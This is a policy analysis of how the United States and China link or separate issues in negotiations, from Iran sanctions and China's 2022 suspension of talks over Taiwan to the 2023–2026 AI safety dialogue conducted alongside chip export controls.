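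The United States joined Israel's attack in June 2025, and European governments restored the UN sanctions that September. At talks in Geneva in February 2026, Iran again refused to discuss missiles and armed groups, according to KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked two days later. Fighting had paused by November, when the Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed a report of a plan to return to the 3.67% enrichment limit and unfreeze $6 billion to $9 billion (*US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal*, 2026). Iran's foreign ministry denied that it was discussing nuclear details.

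### Whether Washington could promise to stop

North Korea and Iran both had reason to doubt that compliance would end the pressure, the assurance problem discussed earlier. American officials wanted to return the North Korean money held at Banco Delta Asia but could not do so for three months. The Obama administration lifted the sanctions on Iran on schedule, but its successor restored them. Even sincere American officials can fail to convince a target, because they do not control private companies or later presidents.

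Banks' reluctance to deal with Iran limited what it gained from the nuclear deal even before Trump withdrew. Stuart Levey, the Treasury official who had urged foreign banks to guard against North Korean business, was chief legal officer of the British bank HSBC by 2016. That May, the secretary of state, John Kerry, encouraged European banks to do lawful business with Iran. Levey replied in the Wall Street Journal that HSBC had no intention of doing so, and that Washington was asking European banks to do business it still forbade to American banks. A bank that misjudged American rules risked enormous fines, while the profits from Iranian customers were small. The Russian banks took North Korea's money because Washington gave them written immunity, but it could hardly do the same for every bank that might deal with Iran.

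The form of the reward also mattered. North Korea received a single payment that Washington could not take back, so it did not have to trust later presidents to honour that part of the deal. It never got the wider access to banks that it seems to have wanted, and the Treasury did not withdraw its finding against Banco Delta Asia until August 2020. Iran's reward was years of oil sales and banking, which any president could cut off. Chips already in China resemble North Korea's cash in this respect, while a promise of future export licences resembles Iran's sanctions relief.

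When the Biden administration tried to revive the Iran agreement in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it again. American negotiators said they could not bind a successor. Iran has since had reason to doubt that negotiating would protect it from attack. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 during a series of American-Iranian talks, and the war of February 2026 began days before technical experts were due to meet in Vienna.

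By November 2026 Iran wanted Washington to act first. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, proposed a two-day exchange, according to Profile's *Переговоры США и Ирана зашли в тупик из-за споров об уране* (2026). On the first day the United States would meet seven conditions, including an end to its naval blockade and oil sanctions and the release of at least $12 billion. The next day, or even two hours later, Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers, and begin nuclear talks. Washington was demanding written guarantees that Iran would never resume enrichment.

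## How China suspended climate, military and nuclear talks over Taiwan, 2021 to 2024

China links issues too. In 1992 it probably retaliated for the American sale of fighter jets to Taiwan by delivering missiles to Pakistan, and after 2021 it made such links openly. Chinese officials told Washington that cooperation on shared problems depended on the rest of the relationship. They twice broke off talks over American support for Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. The United States has no diplomatic relations with Taiwan but sells it weapons.

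### The oasis and the desert

President Biden took office in January 2021 hoping to work with China on climate change while confronting it over trade, technology and human rights. Within a week, his climate envoy, John Kerry, said the United States would not make concessions on any of those disputes in exchange for progress on climate. Zhao Lijian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied the next day that cooperation in particular areas was unlike "flowers that can bloom in a greenhouse despite winter chill". He added that no one should expect China's support in global affairs while interfering in its domestic affairs (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on January 28, 2021* (2021)).

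The foreign minister, Wang Yi, repeated the argument by video when Kerry visited Tianjin that September. According to *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Wang said the Americans wanted climate cooperation to be an "oasis", but an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later become desert too. He asked Washington to act on the "two lists" and "three bottom lines" that China had presented in July. The lists covered American policies that Beijing wanted reversed and individual cases it wanted resolved. They included visa restrictions on Communist Party members and the attempt to extradite the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou from Canada. The bottom lines were that Washington must not undermine China's political system, development or territorial integrity.

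Kerry could not bargain over any of this because his remit covered only climate. He told reporters he had replied that "climate is not ideological, not partisan, and not a geostrategic weapon" (Stanway, 2021, *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out of global warming*).

Both positions made sense as bargaining. If Biden had offered concessions elsewhere in return for climate cooperation, Beijing would have had a reason to hold back on climate and ask for more. But Biden was asking for help with one of his own priorities while keeping every measure that Beijing resented. According to Shi's *Climate crisis*, China saw American climate diplomacy as part of a grand bargain. The Lowy Institute wrote that Chinese policymakers were reluctant to give Washington easy political wins without concessions in return.

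Alex Wang, a climate expert at the University of California, Los Angeles, pointed out to Stanway that Chinese leaders had long said they were cutting emissions because it benefited China. If so, a quarrel with Washington was no reason to slow the cuts.

Wang Yi's warning did not at first stop the two countries from cooperating. Meng went home later in September, but Washington did not meet most of Beijing's other demands. Even so, the two governments issued a joint declaration at the Glasgow climate conference in November 2021 and promised a working group to carry it out. Beijing was evidently not treating its lists of demands as a strict precondition for cooperation.

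### The eight measures of August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. She was the highest-ranking American official to go there in 25 years. China fired missiles into the surrounding waters, and on 5 August it announced eight diplomatic measures, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists. It cancelled three sets of military talks:

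- calls between theatre commanders, the officers in charge of operations in a region
- the Defense Policy Coordination Talks between the two defence ministries
- meetings on safety at sea under a 1998 agreement.

It also suspended cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime, drugs and climate change.

China suspended only some of its talks with the United States. It left alone economic and trade talks, where it hoped Biden would lift Trump's tariffs, as Knickmeyer, Rising and Miller (2022) reported in *China cuts off vital U.S. contacts over Pelosi Taiwan visit*. Contacts between the two presidents and their most senior officials also stayed open. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said the lower-level military dialogues that China had cancelled tend to be better at building understanding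 over time (Xue, 2022, *US, China Trade Accusations Over Beijing's Military Action Around Taiwan*).

China probably lost little by closing these channels, because it valued most of them less than the United States did. American officials had long wanted more contact between the two countries' armed forces. They also wanted Chinese help in stopping the trade in chemicals used to make fentanyl, which accounted for most of the more than 70,000 American deaths from synthetic opioids that year.

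The suspensions were linked enforcement, since Beijing regarded House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit as a breach of American commitments on Taiwan and responded by halting talks on other subjects. China's embassy said it had warned Washington well in advance that a visit would disrupt cooperation, according to China Daily. But such a threat deters only if the government being threatened can prevent the conduct. Biden could not order Pelosi to stay at home, and he had said publicly that the military thought her trip was a bad idea. Chinese officials may have doubted that he was powerless to stop her, because she belonged to his party and flew on an American military plane.

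### How Chinese officials and experts defended the suspension

Kerry said that suspending climate talks punished the world, particularly developing countries, more than it punished the United States. His Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, replied in an interview that the two countries had been about to carry out their 2021 agreements when Pelosi's visit forced China to stop (Hou, 2022, *US responsible for climate talks halt, envoy says*). He also questioned America's standing to complain, because it had abandoned the Kyoto Protocol on emissions in 2001 and left the Paris climate agreement in 2020. Xie thought the sanctions America imposed on Chinese solar companies in 2021, over allegations of forced labour in Xinjiang, had damaged the mood for cooperation and the growth of renewable energy.

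Zhang Jianyu, executive director of the BRI Green Development Institute, told China Daily that the United States had undermined a core Chinese interest and that China's reaction was understandable. Another expert, who worked for an international non-profit and asked not to be named, argued that countries need political trust before they can cooperate.

Xie's complaint about solar sanctions is the strongest of these arguments because the sanctions directly affected climate work. The argument about trust makes sense for joint projects, which need money and shared information, but it is much weaker for talks on safety at sea, which are meant to prevent accidents between armed forces that distrust each other.

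Defenders of the suspension, including the Global Times opinion article *Halting climate talks with US won't hinder China's contribution* (2022), also said that China would keep cutting emissions and taking part in United Nations climate negotiations. If this was right, Kerry had exaggerated the harm, but Beijing had also imposed a weaker penalty than its announcement suggested.

### How the channels reopened

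*Biden's thaw with China could shape the climate talks* (Schonhardt, 2022) reports that Kerry and Xie kept in touch informally, but that Kerry said Biden and Xi would have to restart formal talks. The two presidents met in Bali, Indonesia, on 14 November 2022 and agreed that senior officials should resume work on climate and other issues. Biden restated existing American policy on Taiwan but announced no concession.

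A new dispute soon interrupted the recovery. In February 2023 a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across the United States, and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, postponed a trip to Beijing. This delayed a broad set of talks, although Washington had earlier objected when Beijing closed channels over an unrelated dispute. After an American fighter shot the balloon down, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

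Kerry returned to Beijing for climate talks in July 2023. During his visit, Xi said in a speech that China alone would decide the path and pace of its emissions cuts (Bland, *Decentering the U.S.-China Relationship in the Climate Agenda*). Kerry and Xie met again in early November at Sunnylands, an estate in California. The *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (Kerry and Xie, 2023), published on 14 November, put into operation the working group that the United States and China had promised in Glasgow two years earlier. The two governments also agreed to restart a forum on energy efficiency and begin technical work on methane.

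The next day Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to restore the military channels and cooperation on drugs, and to hold talks on AI. Some channels took many more months to reopen. In the table, the count starts on 5 August 2022 for six of the eight channels.

| Channel | First round of talks or action afterwards | Approximate months closed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | July 2023 | 11 |
| Defence policy talks | January 2024 | 17 |
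| Drugs | January 2024 | 18 |
| Safety at sea | April 2024 | 20 |
| Return of migrants | June 2024 | 23 |
| Calls between theatre commanders | September 2024 | 25 |

Washington made a visible concession only on drugs. In 2020 the Commerce Department put a Chinese police forensic science institute on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, over abuses in Xinjiang. Beijing complained that the listing obstructed cooperation against drugs. The department removed the institute the day after the 2023 summit, and the State Department said China's willingness to act against fentanyl ingredients justified the removal. In September 2024 China imposed controls on three of these ingredients.

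This was a small package deal in which Washington removed an export control. It is some evidence that Beijing will trade cooperation on a shared danger for relief from such controls. But giving a police laboratory access to American equipment posed little military risk, while selling advanced chips might pose a great deal. Beijing's complaint about the institute also predated Pelosi's visit by two years, so the deal settled a grievance unrelated to Taiwan.

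The military channels reopened without a comparable American concession. Beijing had wanted Washington to lift its sanctions on Li Shangfu, who became defence minister in March 2023, before he would formally meet his American counterpart. Washington kept the sanctions, and the dispute ended when China dismissed Li that October for unrelated reasons. Xi probably also wanted a successful summit while foreign investment in China was falling. Earlier summits had helped bring about Chinese concessions on nuclear exports in 1997, and probably on missile exports in 2002.

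### One round of nuclear talks

On 6 November 2023, before the summit, American and Chinese officials met in Washington for their first nuclear arms control talks in five years. No second round followed. By January 2024 a White House official was urging Beijing to respond to "some of our more substantive ideas on risk reduction", according to VOA's *China says nuclear arms talks with US halted over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024).

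On 17 July 2024, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that American arms sales to Taiwan and other actions had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere for continuing the arms control consultations". He said that China had therefore decided to "hold off" discussing a new round, and that the responsibility lay fully with the United States (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024).

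State Department spokesman Matthew Miller replied that this approach "undermines strategic stability" and "increases the risk of arms race dynamics". He accused China of following Russia's lead, according to VOA's *PRC Suspends Nuclear Arms Talks With the United States*. In February 2023, Russia had cited American support for Ukraine when it suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The Biden administration preferred delinking, which it called "compartmentalization".

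The arms sales alone do not explain China's decision well. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four packages that Washington approved between December 2023 and June 2024, worth $300 million, $75 million, $300 million and $360 million. The total is just over $1 billion, compared with $5.8 billion for the 1992 fighter sale. Congress also provided $2 billion in April 2024 to finance Taiwanese arms purchases. But Washington had first offered Taiwan such financing, worth $80 million, in August 2023, and China still came to the talks that November.

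Lin was also answering a question about American complaints that China had been declining a new round for weeks, so the refusal predated the announcement. Beijing had other reasons to avoid the talks. The Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had more than 500 nuclear warheads and was building more, while the American stockpile held about 3,700. China has long argued that the two largest nuclear powers should cut their arsenals first, and secrecy helps protect a smaller force from a surprise attack. The arms sales may have tipped the decision, or they may have given Beijing an excuse to end talks it already disliked. If they were only an excuse, holding back on arms sales would have gotten American negotiators another meeting but probably little progress on warheads.

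This time Beijing suspended only one set of talks. Blinken met Wang in Laos ten days after Lin's announcement (US Department of State, *Secretary Blinken's Meeting with People's Republic of China (PRC) Director*, 2024), and the theatre commanders held their first call that September. In November, Xi and Biden committed to keeping AI out of nuclear command and control.

### What stopped when the meetings stopped

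The suspensions did different amounts of damage. Domestic climate policy continued in both countries, as experts had hoped it would (Borenstein and Larson, 2022, *On China, US and Climate, Action, Not Talk Is Key*). Biden signed the largest climate law in American history eleven days after China's announcement, and in 2023 China installed more than twice as much solar power as in 2022. The two governments mainly lost joint work, such as the methane exchanges they had planned in Glasgow.

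Cooperation on drugs and migrants was harder to separate from the meetings. The United States cannot easily deport people to China unless Chinese officials confirm who they are and let the plane land.

The 1998 agreement on safety at sea stayed in force, but the two militaries stopped holding the meetings where they discuss dangerous encounters. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The suspension did not start this increase, which began before Pelosi's visit, but it left the officers involved with fewer ways to discuss it. A channel for AI incidents could be just as vulnerable, because it would also consist of technical contacts that Beijing could close with little loss to itself during an unrelated dispute.

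The suspensions did not persuade Washington to stop selling arms to Taiwan, though they may have made visits by senior American politicians less likely. In April 2023 Pelosi's successor, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, in California instead of Taipei. But the missiles and warships around Taiwan in August 2022 were a more obvious reason for caution than the loss of climate talks.

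China resumed climate and military talks despite US chip controls. Washington introduced the controls in October 2022, and five weeks later Xi agreed to revive climate talks, although disputes over technology remained unresolved (S&P Global, *US, China agree to facilitate COP27 success, but differences remain*, 2022). Washington tightened the controls in October 2023, four weeks before the Sunnylands statement and the agreement to restore military contacts. Beijing objected to the controls both times, but it broke off the climate, military and nuclear talks only over Taiwan.

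## Chip controls and the US-China AI talks, 2023 to 2026

At a summit in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts between the United States and China and to begin government talks on the risks of advanced AI. Over the next three years, the United States tightened its chip controls several times and gave up some of them in negotiations. Neither government has announced a deal in which the United States eased a control in return for a Chinese commitment on AI safety.

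### Geneva and Lima

The two delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the senior technology official on the National Security Council, and Seth Center, a technology specialist at the State Department, led the Americans. Yang Tao, who led the Chinese side, was responsible for the whole relationship with the United States as head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. A week before the meeting, the Commerce Department had revoked licences that let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

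The official accounts of the meeting fit the participants' recollection that the Chinese side soon turned to export controls. Washington said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while Beijing said it had taken a stern position on American restrictions. Both called the exchange constructive, but the two governments did not hold a second round under Biden.

The American delegation had nothing to offer on chips because Biden's officials regarded the controls as a national security matter and would not negotiate over them. Chinese negotiators may have raised the controls only to put their objection on record. There were other obstacles to a second round. An American election was approaching, and in July 2024 Beijing suspended nuclear talks because of arms sales to Taiwan.

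The two governments still cooperated on nonbinding resolutions in the United Nations General Assembly, which did not require a bilateral meeting. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI.

At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the statement in their written accounts. Washington did not ease any chip controls in return. Two weeks later it restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, and put about 140 more organisations on its Entity List. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, three minerals used in electronics and weapons.

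The Lima statement is the clearest evidence from the Biden years that Beijing would accept an AI safety commitment without relief on chips. But China gave up little by making this commitment, since neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and the statement included no inspections and no limits on using AI to detect an attack or advise commanders. China's agreement to it is therefore weak evidence that China would report its own accidents.

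### Export controls become bargaining material

The Trump administration was more willing to negotiate over the controls. In April 2025 it told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall just outside the 2023 restrictions. The requirement amounted to a ban, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. That month Trump also raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%. China responded with 125% tariffs and began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Rare earths are metals used in electric motors, missiles and many other products, and China refines most of the world's supply.

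A truce in May 2025 cut the tariffs, but each side soon accused the other of breaking it. American officials said China was approving rare earth exports too slowly. Chinese officials objected to American guidance warning companies worldwide that using Huawei's AI chips could violate US export rules. Washington then stopped sales of chip design software and some aircraft parts to China. In London in June, Beijing agreed to speed up its rare earth licences and Washington agreed to lift these new restrictions.

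In July the administration said it would also let Nvidia sell the H20 again. American officials had earlier said the H20 was not up for negotiation, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick now said it had been part of the deal on magnets. Bessent also said Washington had used it in the negotiations. By Oye's test, the ban on design software came close to extortion, because Washington imposed it during the dispute and dropped it as soon as Beijing gave way. The H20 ban is harder to classify because officials had justified it on security grounds, and if their fears were sincere, lifting it would be a real concession.

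Beijing placed little value on access to the H20. At the end of July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible security flaws in the chip, and officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Lutnick had said on television that the United States was not selling China its best chips, or even its third best, and wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. The Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders found these remarks insulting and that this contributed to the decision to discourage purchases. If so, Lutnick's description of the concession reduced its value to China.

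Another round began on 29 September 2025, when the United States extended its Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Until then, listed companies could often keep buying American technology through subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced much broader rare earth controls. Foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the products' value. Trump threatened a further 100% tariff. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and suspended most of these measures for a year.

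| | What Washington gave | What Beijing gave |
|---|---|---|
| London talks and their aftermath, June and July 2025 | Lifted restrictions on chip design software and aircraft parts; allowed H20 sales | Faster licences for rare earths and magnets |
| Busan, October 2025 | Suspended the rule on affiliates and new port fees; halved a 20% tariff imposed over fentanyl | Suspended the October rare earth controls and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony; promised to buy soybeans and act against fentanyl ingredients |

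These package deals show that Washington can trade at least some export controls. But in exchange Beijing mainly eased its own restrictions, and neither deal covered AI safety. The strictest American controls, on the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, stayed in force. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that China can win relief from American controls by imposing painful controls in return. That lesson gives Beijing a reason to build more leverage, but no particular reason to offer incident reports.

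Trump then gave up possible leverage without publicly asking Beijing for anything. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The licensing rules followed in January 2026. China had made no commitment, on AI safety or anything else, that Washington could later hold it to.

### Two summits and a new dialogue

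Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of AI safety talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. But they signed nothing on AI. By mid-September, the licensed chips were still not being shipped, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

That month, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, before Xi's state visit to Washington and called their discussions on trade and AI a success (CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026)). China's commerce ministry then announced that the two governments had held their first dialogue on AI at the latest round of trade consultations, which also covered tariffs and extending the trade truce (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). On 26 September the two governments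 confirmed that they would continue the dialogue and set up the channel for AI incidents.

The two governments described the dialogue slightly differently. Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026) that it would cover the "risks and benefits" of artificial intelligence and that the next round would take place in November. The White House used Trump's term, "super intelligence". The Chinese wording leaves room to discuss access to the technology as well as its dangers, since Beijing could describe chips as necessary for sharing the benefits.

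Neither side reported any change to chip controls. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists the main results of the May and September summits as new bodies for trade and investment, a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, better communication on AI risks, and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027. Outside the summits, each government kept adding to its own export controls. On 16 October, while the AI safety talks were making progress, Beijing proposed restricting exports of some Chinese technology, including AI, on national security grounds (PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026)).

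A Chinese official involved in the negotiations said that time had been short in September and that the two sides would take up specific problems in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television. The commentary predicted that the two sides would define what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then have to decide which incidents a government must report, how soon, what information it must share, and what happens if it doesn't. The commentary also called for wider discussion of AI governance, with more countries taking part. This agenda did not mention chips.

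Progress on that agenda was slow. On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that the two sides had talked at a technical level and heard each other's views, but "we don't have anything to announce" (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)). A week later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

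### How much China still wants American chips

Nvidia's sales to China shrank quickly. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, the company earned $17.1 billion from China and Hong Kong, about 13% of its revenue. In the three months to October 2025, Washington allowed H20 sales but Beijing discouraged them, and they came to only about $50 million. That October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said its share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

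The H200 did not reverse the decline. Bessent said in November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" because they were trying to build their own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

China's output of AI chips has been growing from a low base. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chip in 2026. By comparison, analysts estimated that Nvidia sold about a million H20s in China in 2024. Counting chips overstates China's position, because Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's best and harder to train large models on.

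Low demand for imported chips is also partly a result of policy. Beijing steers Chinese companies away from Nvidia to give domestic manufacturers customers, but some companies still want Nvidia chips and rent them abroad. The Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips (The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*). Beijing could therefore turn down an offer of H200s and still be hurt by a rule on remote access.

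### The remote access rule and the Shenzhen summit

Trump's administration was already divided over chips in early November. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) cites a CNN report that Bessent had challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room. On 12 November Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of the controls, resigned over a personal scandal. The scandal involved a former executive of a Singapore company that American officials were investigating over suspected chip smuggling. The Republicans had also just lost ground in the midterm elections, and both events strengthened those who wanted stricter rules. A rule this detailed must have been in preparation before Huang resigned, but his departure may have made it easier to issue.

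The Commerce Department published the rule on Monday, 16 November. It applied to data centres serving companies from any country under an American arms embargo, including China, Iran and Russia. On Tuesday China's commerce ministry said that "if the US persists, China will take countermeasures", but also called for a return to consultation (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). The ministry set no deadline, so Beijing could wait without appearing to back down.

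On Wednesday Xi met Trump at Shenzhen airport, the first foreign leader he had met at an airport since taking power in 2012. That same day, American and Chinese naval officers began three days of talks in Shanghai on safety at sea (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)). Beijing had cancelled talks under the same agreement after Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, but it let these go ahead two days after the new chip rule.

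The leaders met for about an hour on Thursday, the day the rule took effect. According to Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xi also urged Washington to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. In public remarks in Shenzhen, Trump said his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said "we have to watch it" (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

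Bessent gave a more specific account on CNBC on Friday, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA reported that the written statements after the summit did not contain this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* compared Bessent's version with the Chinese foreign ministry's and found that the Chinese text mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems.

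| Subject | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI should always remain under human control | Humans should always be involved in military decisions, and AI should not conduct major operations on its own |
| Form | Written report of Xi's remarks | Bessent's television interview |
| Chip controls | Not mentioned | Bessent said the US would restrict sales of advanced chips |
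| Incident alerts | A general call for communication and coordination on AI risks | Bessent had said before the summit that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel |

The two accounts of human control are compatible, but the Chinese version commits Beijing to less. Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into a promise about weapons, or Xi may have agreed in private to something he didn't want in writing. The Lima commitment covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments had published it. A commander could not apply the Shenzhen agreement without knowing which operations count as major and whether a human must approve each strike or only the whole operation. Still, if Bessent's account is accurate, Washington again obtained a statement about human control without easing its chip controls. Bessent also said the two presidents had not discussed Huang (Rediff's *Humans Will Always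 Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

### After the summit

Chinese and American officials held their first talks on farm trade under the new Board of Trade in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, a week after the chip rule (Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026)). On the second day, China's commerce ministry extended its suspension of the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The suspension had been in place since the Busan truce and was about to expire, so Beijing could have retaliated for the chip rule by letting it lapse, without announcing any new restriction.

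The extension runs only to 27 January 2027, according to Fraza's *Китай зробив новий крок у торговельному протистоянні зі США*, a Ukrainian report on the decision. Two months is a short reprieve for an American company planning its supplies, and it leaves the threat in place. A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines also announced an order for 50 Boeing aircraft, which helped to meet a promise from the May summit. By then Nvidia had brought Huang back as chief executive, after Trump lobbied for it. The Straits Times found no evidence that the Chinese decisions were connected with Huang's return.

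Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed a session of the AI dialogue for 27 November, with He and Bessent in charge of their delegations' work. In a 24 November essay for the Chinese business magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Abiri (2026) still described the session as due that month. It is unclear whether it took place. Reports on US-China relations from the days that followed, including The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) and Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*, do not mention one.

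Accounts also differ on whether it would have been the first formal session. Beijing counts the September exchange as the first, but a Bloomberg report of 17 November, carried by The Straits Times, described the "first AI dialogue over safety issues" as still to come. Both descriptions could be fair if the September exchange was a short item in a long round of trade talks.

On 30 November China announced that exporters of some advanced legged robots would need licences from 29 December. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) called this a tit-for-tat response to American restrictions on foreign robots in July. The announcement is therefore doubtful evidence that China was retaliating for the chip rule, although it added to Beijing's controls. On the same day several American agencies warned companies that, under new Chinese regulations, their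 assets could be seized if they complied with American sanctions or export controls.

The commerce ministry finally listed the chip rule among its grievances in its reply on 1 December. It said that since the Busan summit Washington had restricted remote access to computing power abroad to try to suppress Chinese AI, and that American communications regulators had taken more than 20 measures against China (HK01's *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*). It asked Washington to stop such measures but did not threaten the AI talks.

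Trump and Xi are next due to meet on 14 and 15 December at the G20 summit in Miami. As of 5 December, Trump was saying that Xi would attend (RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)). *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investment site, cites the South China Morning Post and reports that the agenda includes trade, AI regulation and tensions over Taiwan.

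### Why Beijing did not call off the talks

China had closed eight channels within days of Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, but three weeks after the chip rule it had not publicly closed any. This may be because the two governments had separated the issues. Xi's remarks on AI did not mention chips, the naval and farm talks went ahead, and Chinese officials complained about the rule itself. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing understood that different American agencies had "different practices". That explanation let Beijing blame the Commerce Department without accusing Trump of breaking his word.

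The way the talks are organised, however, makes linkage easier. The AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, and Bessent and He lead both. Chinese officials who want relief from chip controls can therefore raise it with the same counterparts, whereas with Kerry, whose remit was only climate, they had to take other demands to another ministry. This makes a package deal easier to negotiate, but it also makes the dialogue easier to use as leverage if the trade truce fails. Beijing and Washington kept the issues separate in November, but they have set up nothing to keep them separate in a worse dispute.

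The talks may also have survived because they have too little substance to be worth cancelling. Beijing can penalize Washington by cancelling them only if Washington values what it would lose, which so far is a series of technical conversations and an incident channel with no published rules. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that a key test of the summits would be whether the leaders' agreements became working arrangements. If American officials came to rely on Chinese alerts about dangerous incidents, a threat by Beijing to suspend them would be more serious.

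But Beijing also loses little by canceling talks that have little substance. In 2024, it suspended nuclear arms control talks after a single round that had produced nothing. Something else must explain why it did not cancel the AI dialogue, whether the subject of the dispute, Beijing's own interest in AI risks, or Xi's stake in a friendly summit. The most obvious difference is that China suspended the nuclear talks over Taiwan, which it calls a core interest and has treated differently from chips since the controls of October 2022.

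MacCarthy (2026) offered another explanation in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, three days before the rule appeared. He predicted that Washington would tighten its controls and that the dialogue would continue anyway. He thinks Chinese leaders would rather use inferior Huawei chips for a while than let their AI systems depend on American ones, because Washington could exploit that dependence at any time. If he is right, more controls serve Beijing's industrial policy and give it little reason to retaliate.

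This fits Beijing's treatment of the H20 and the H200, but some Chinese companies have much more to lose. A person familiar with Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer that prefers to rent chips abroad, told Reuters that losing all access to those chips could increase the time between its major models from six months to a year or more, and that computing capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Moonshot is looking for data centres in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. A person familiar with another developer, Z.AI, said the rule could delay its next flagship model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers.

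Triolo told VOA that the effect would vary by company. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on chips abroad, while Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei, according to Lin. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. China has a partial substitute for foreign chips, but its quality is still uncertain. China's leaders may be willing to accept the harm from the controls, but they can't yet know how large it will be.

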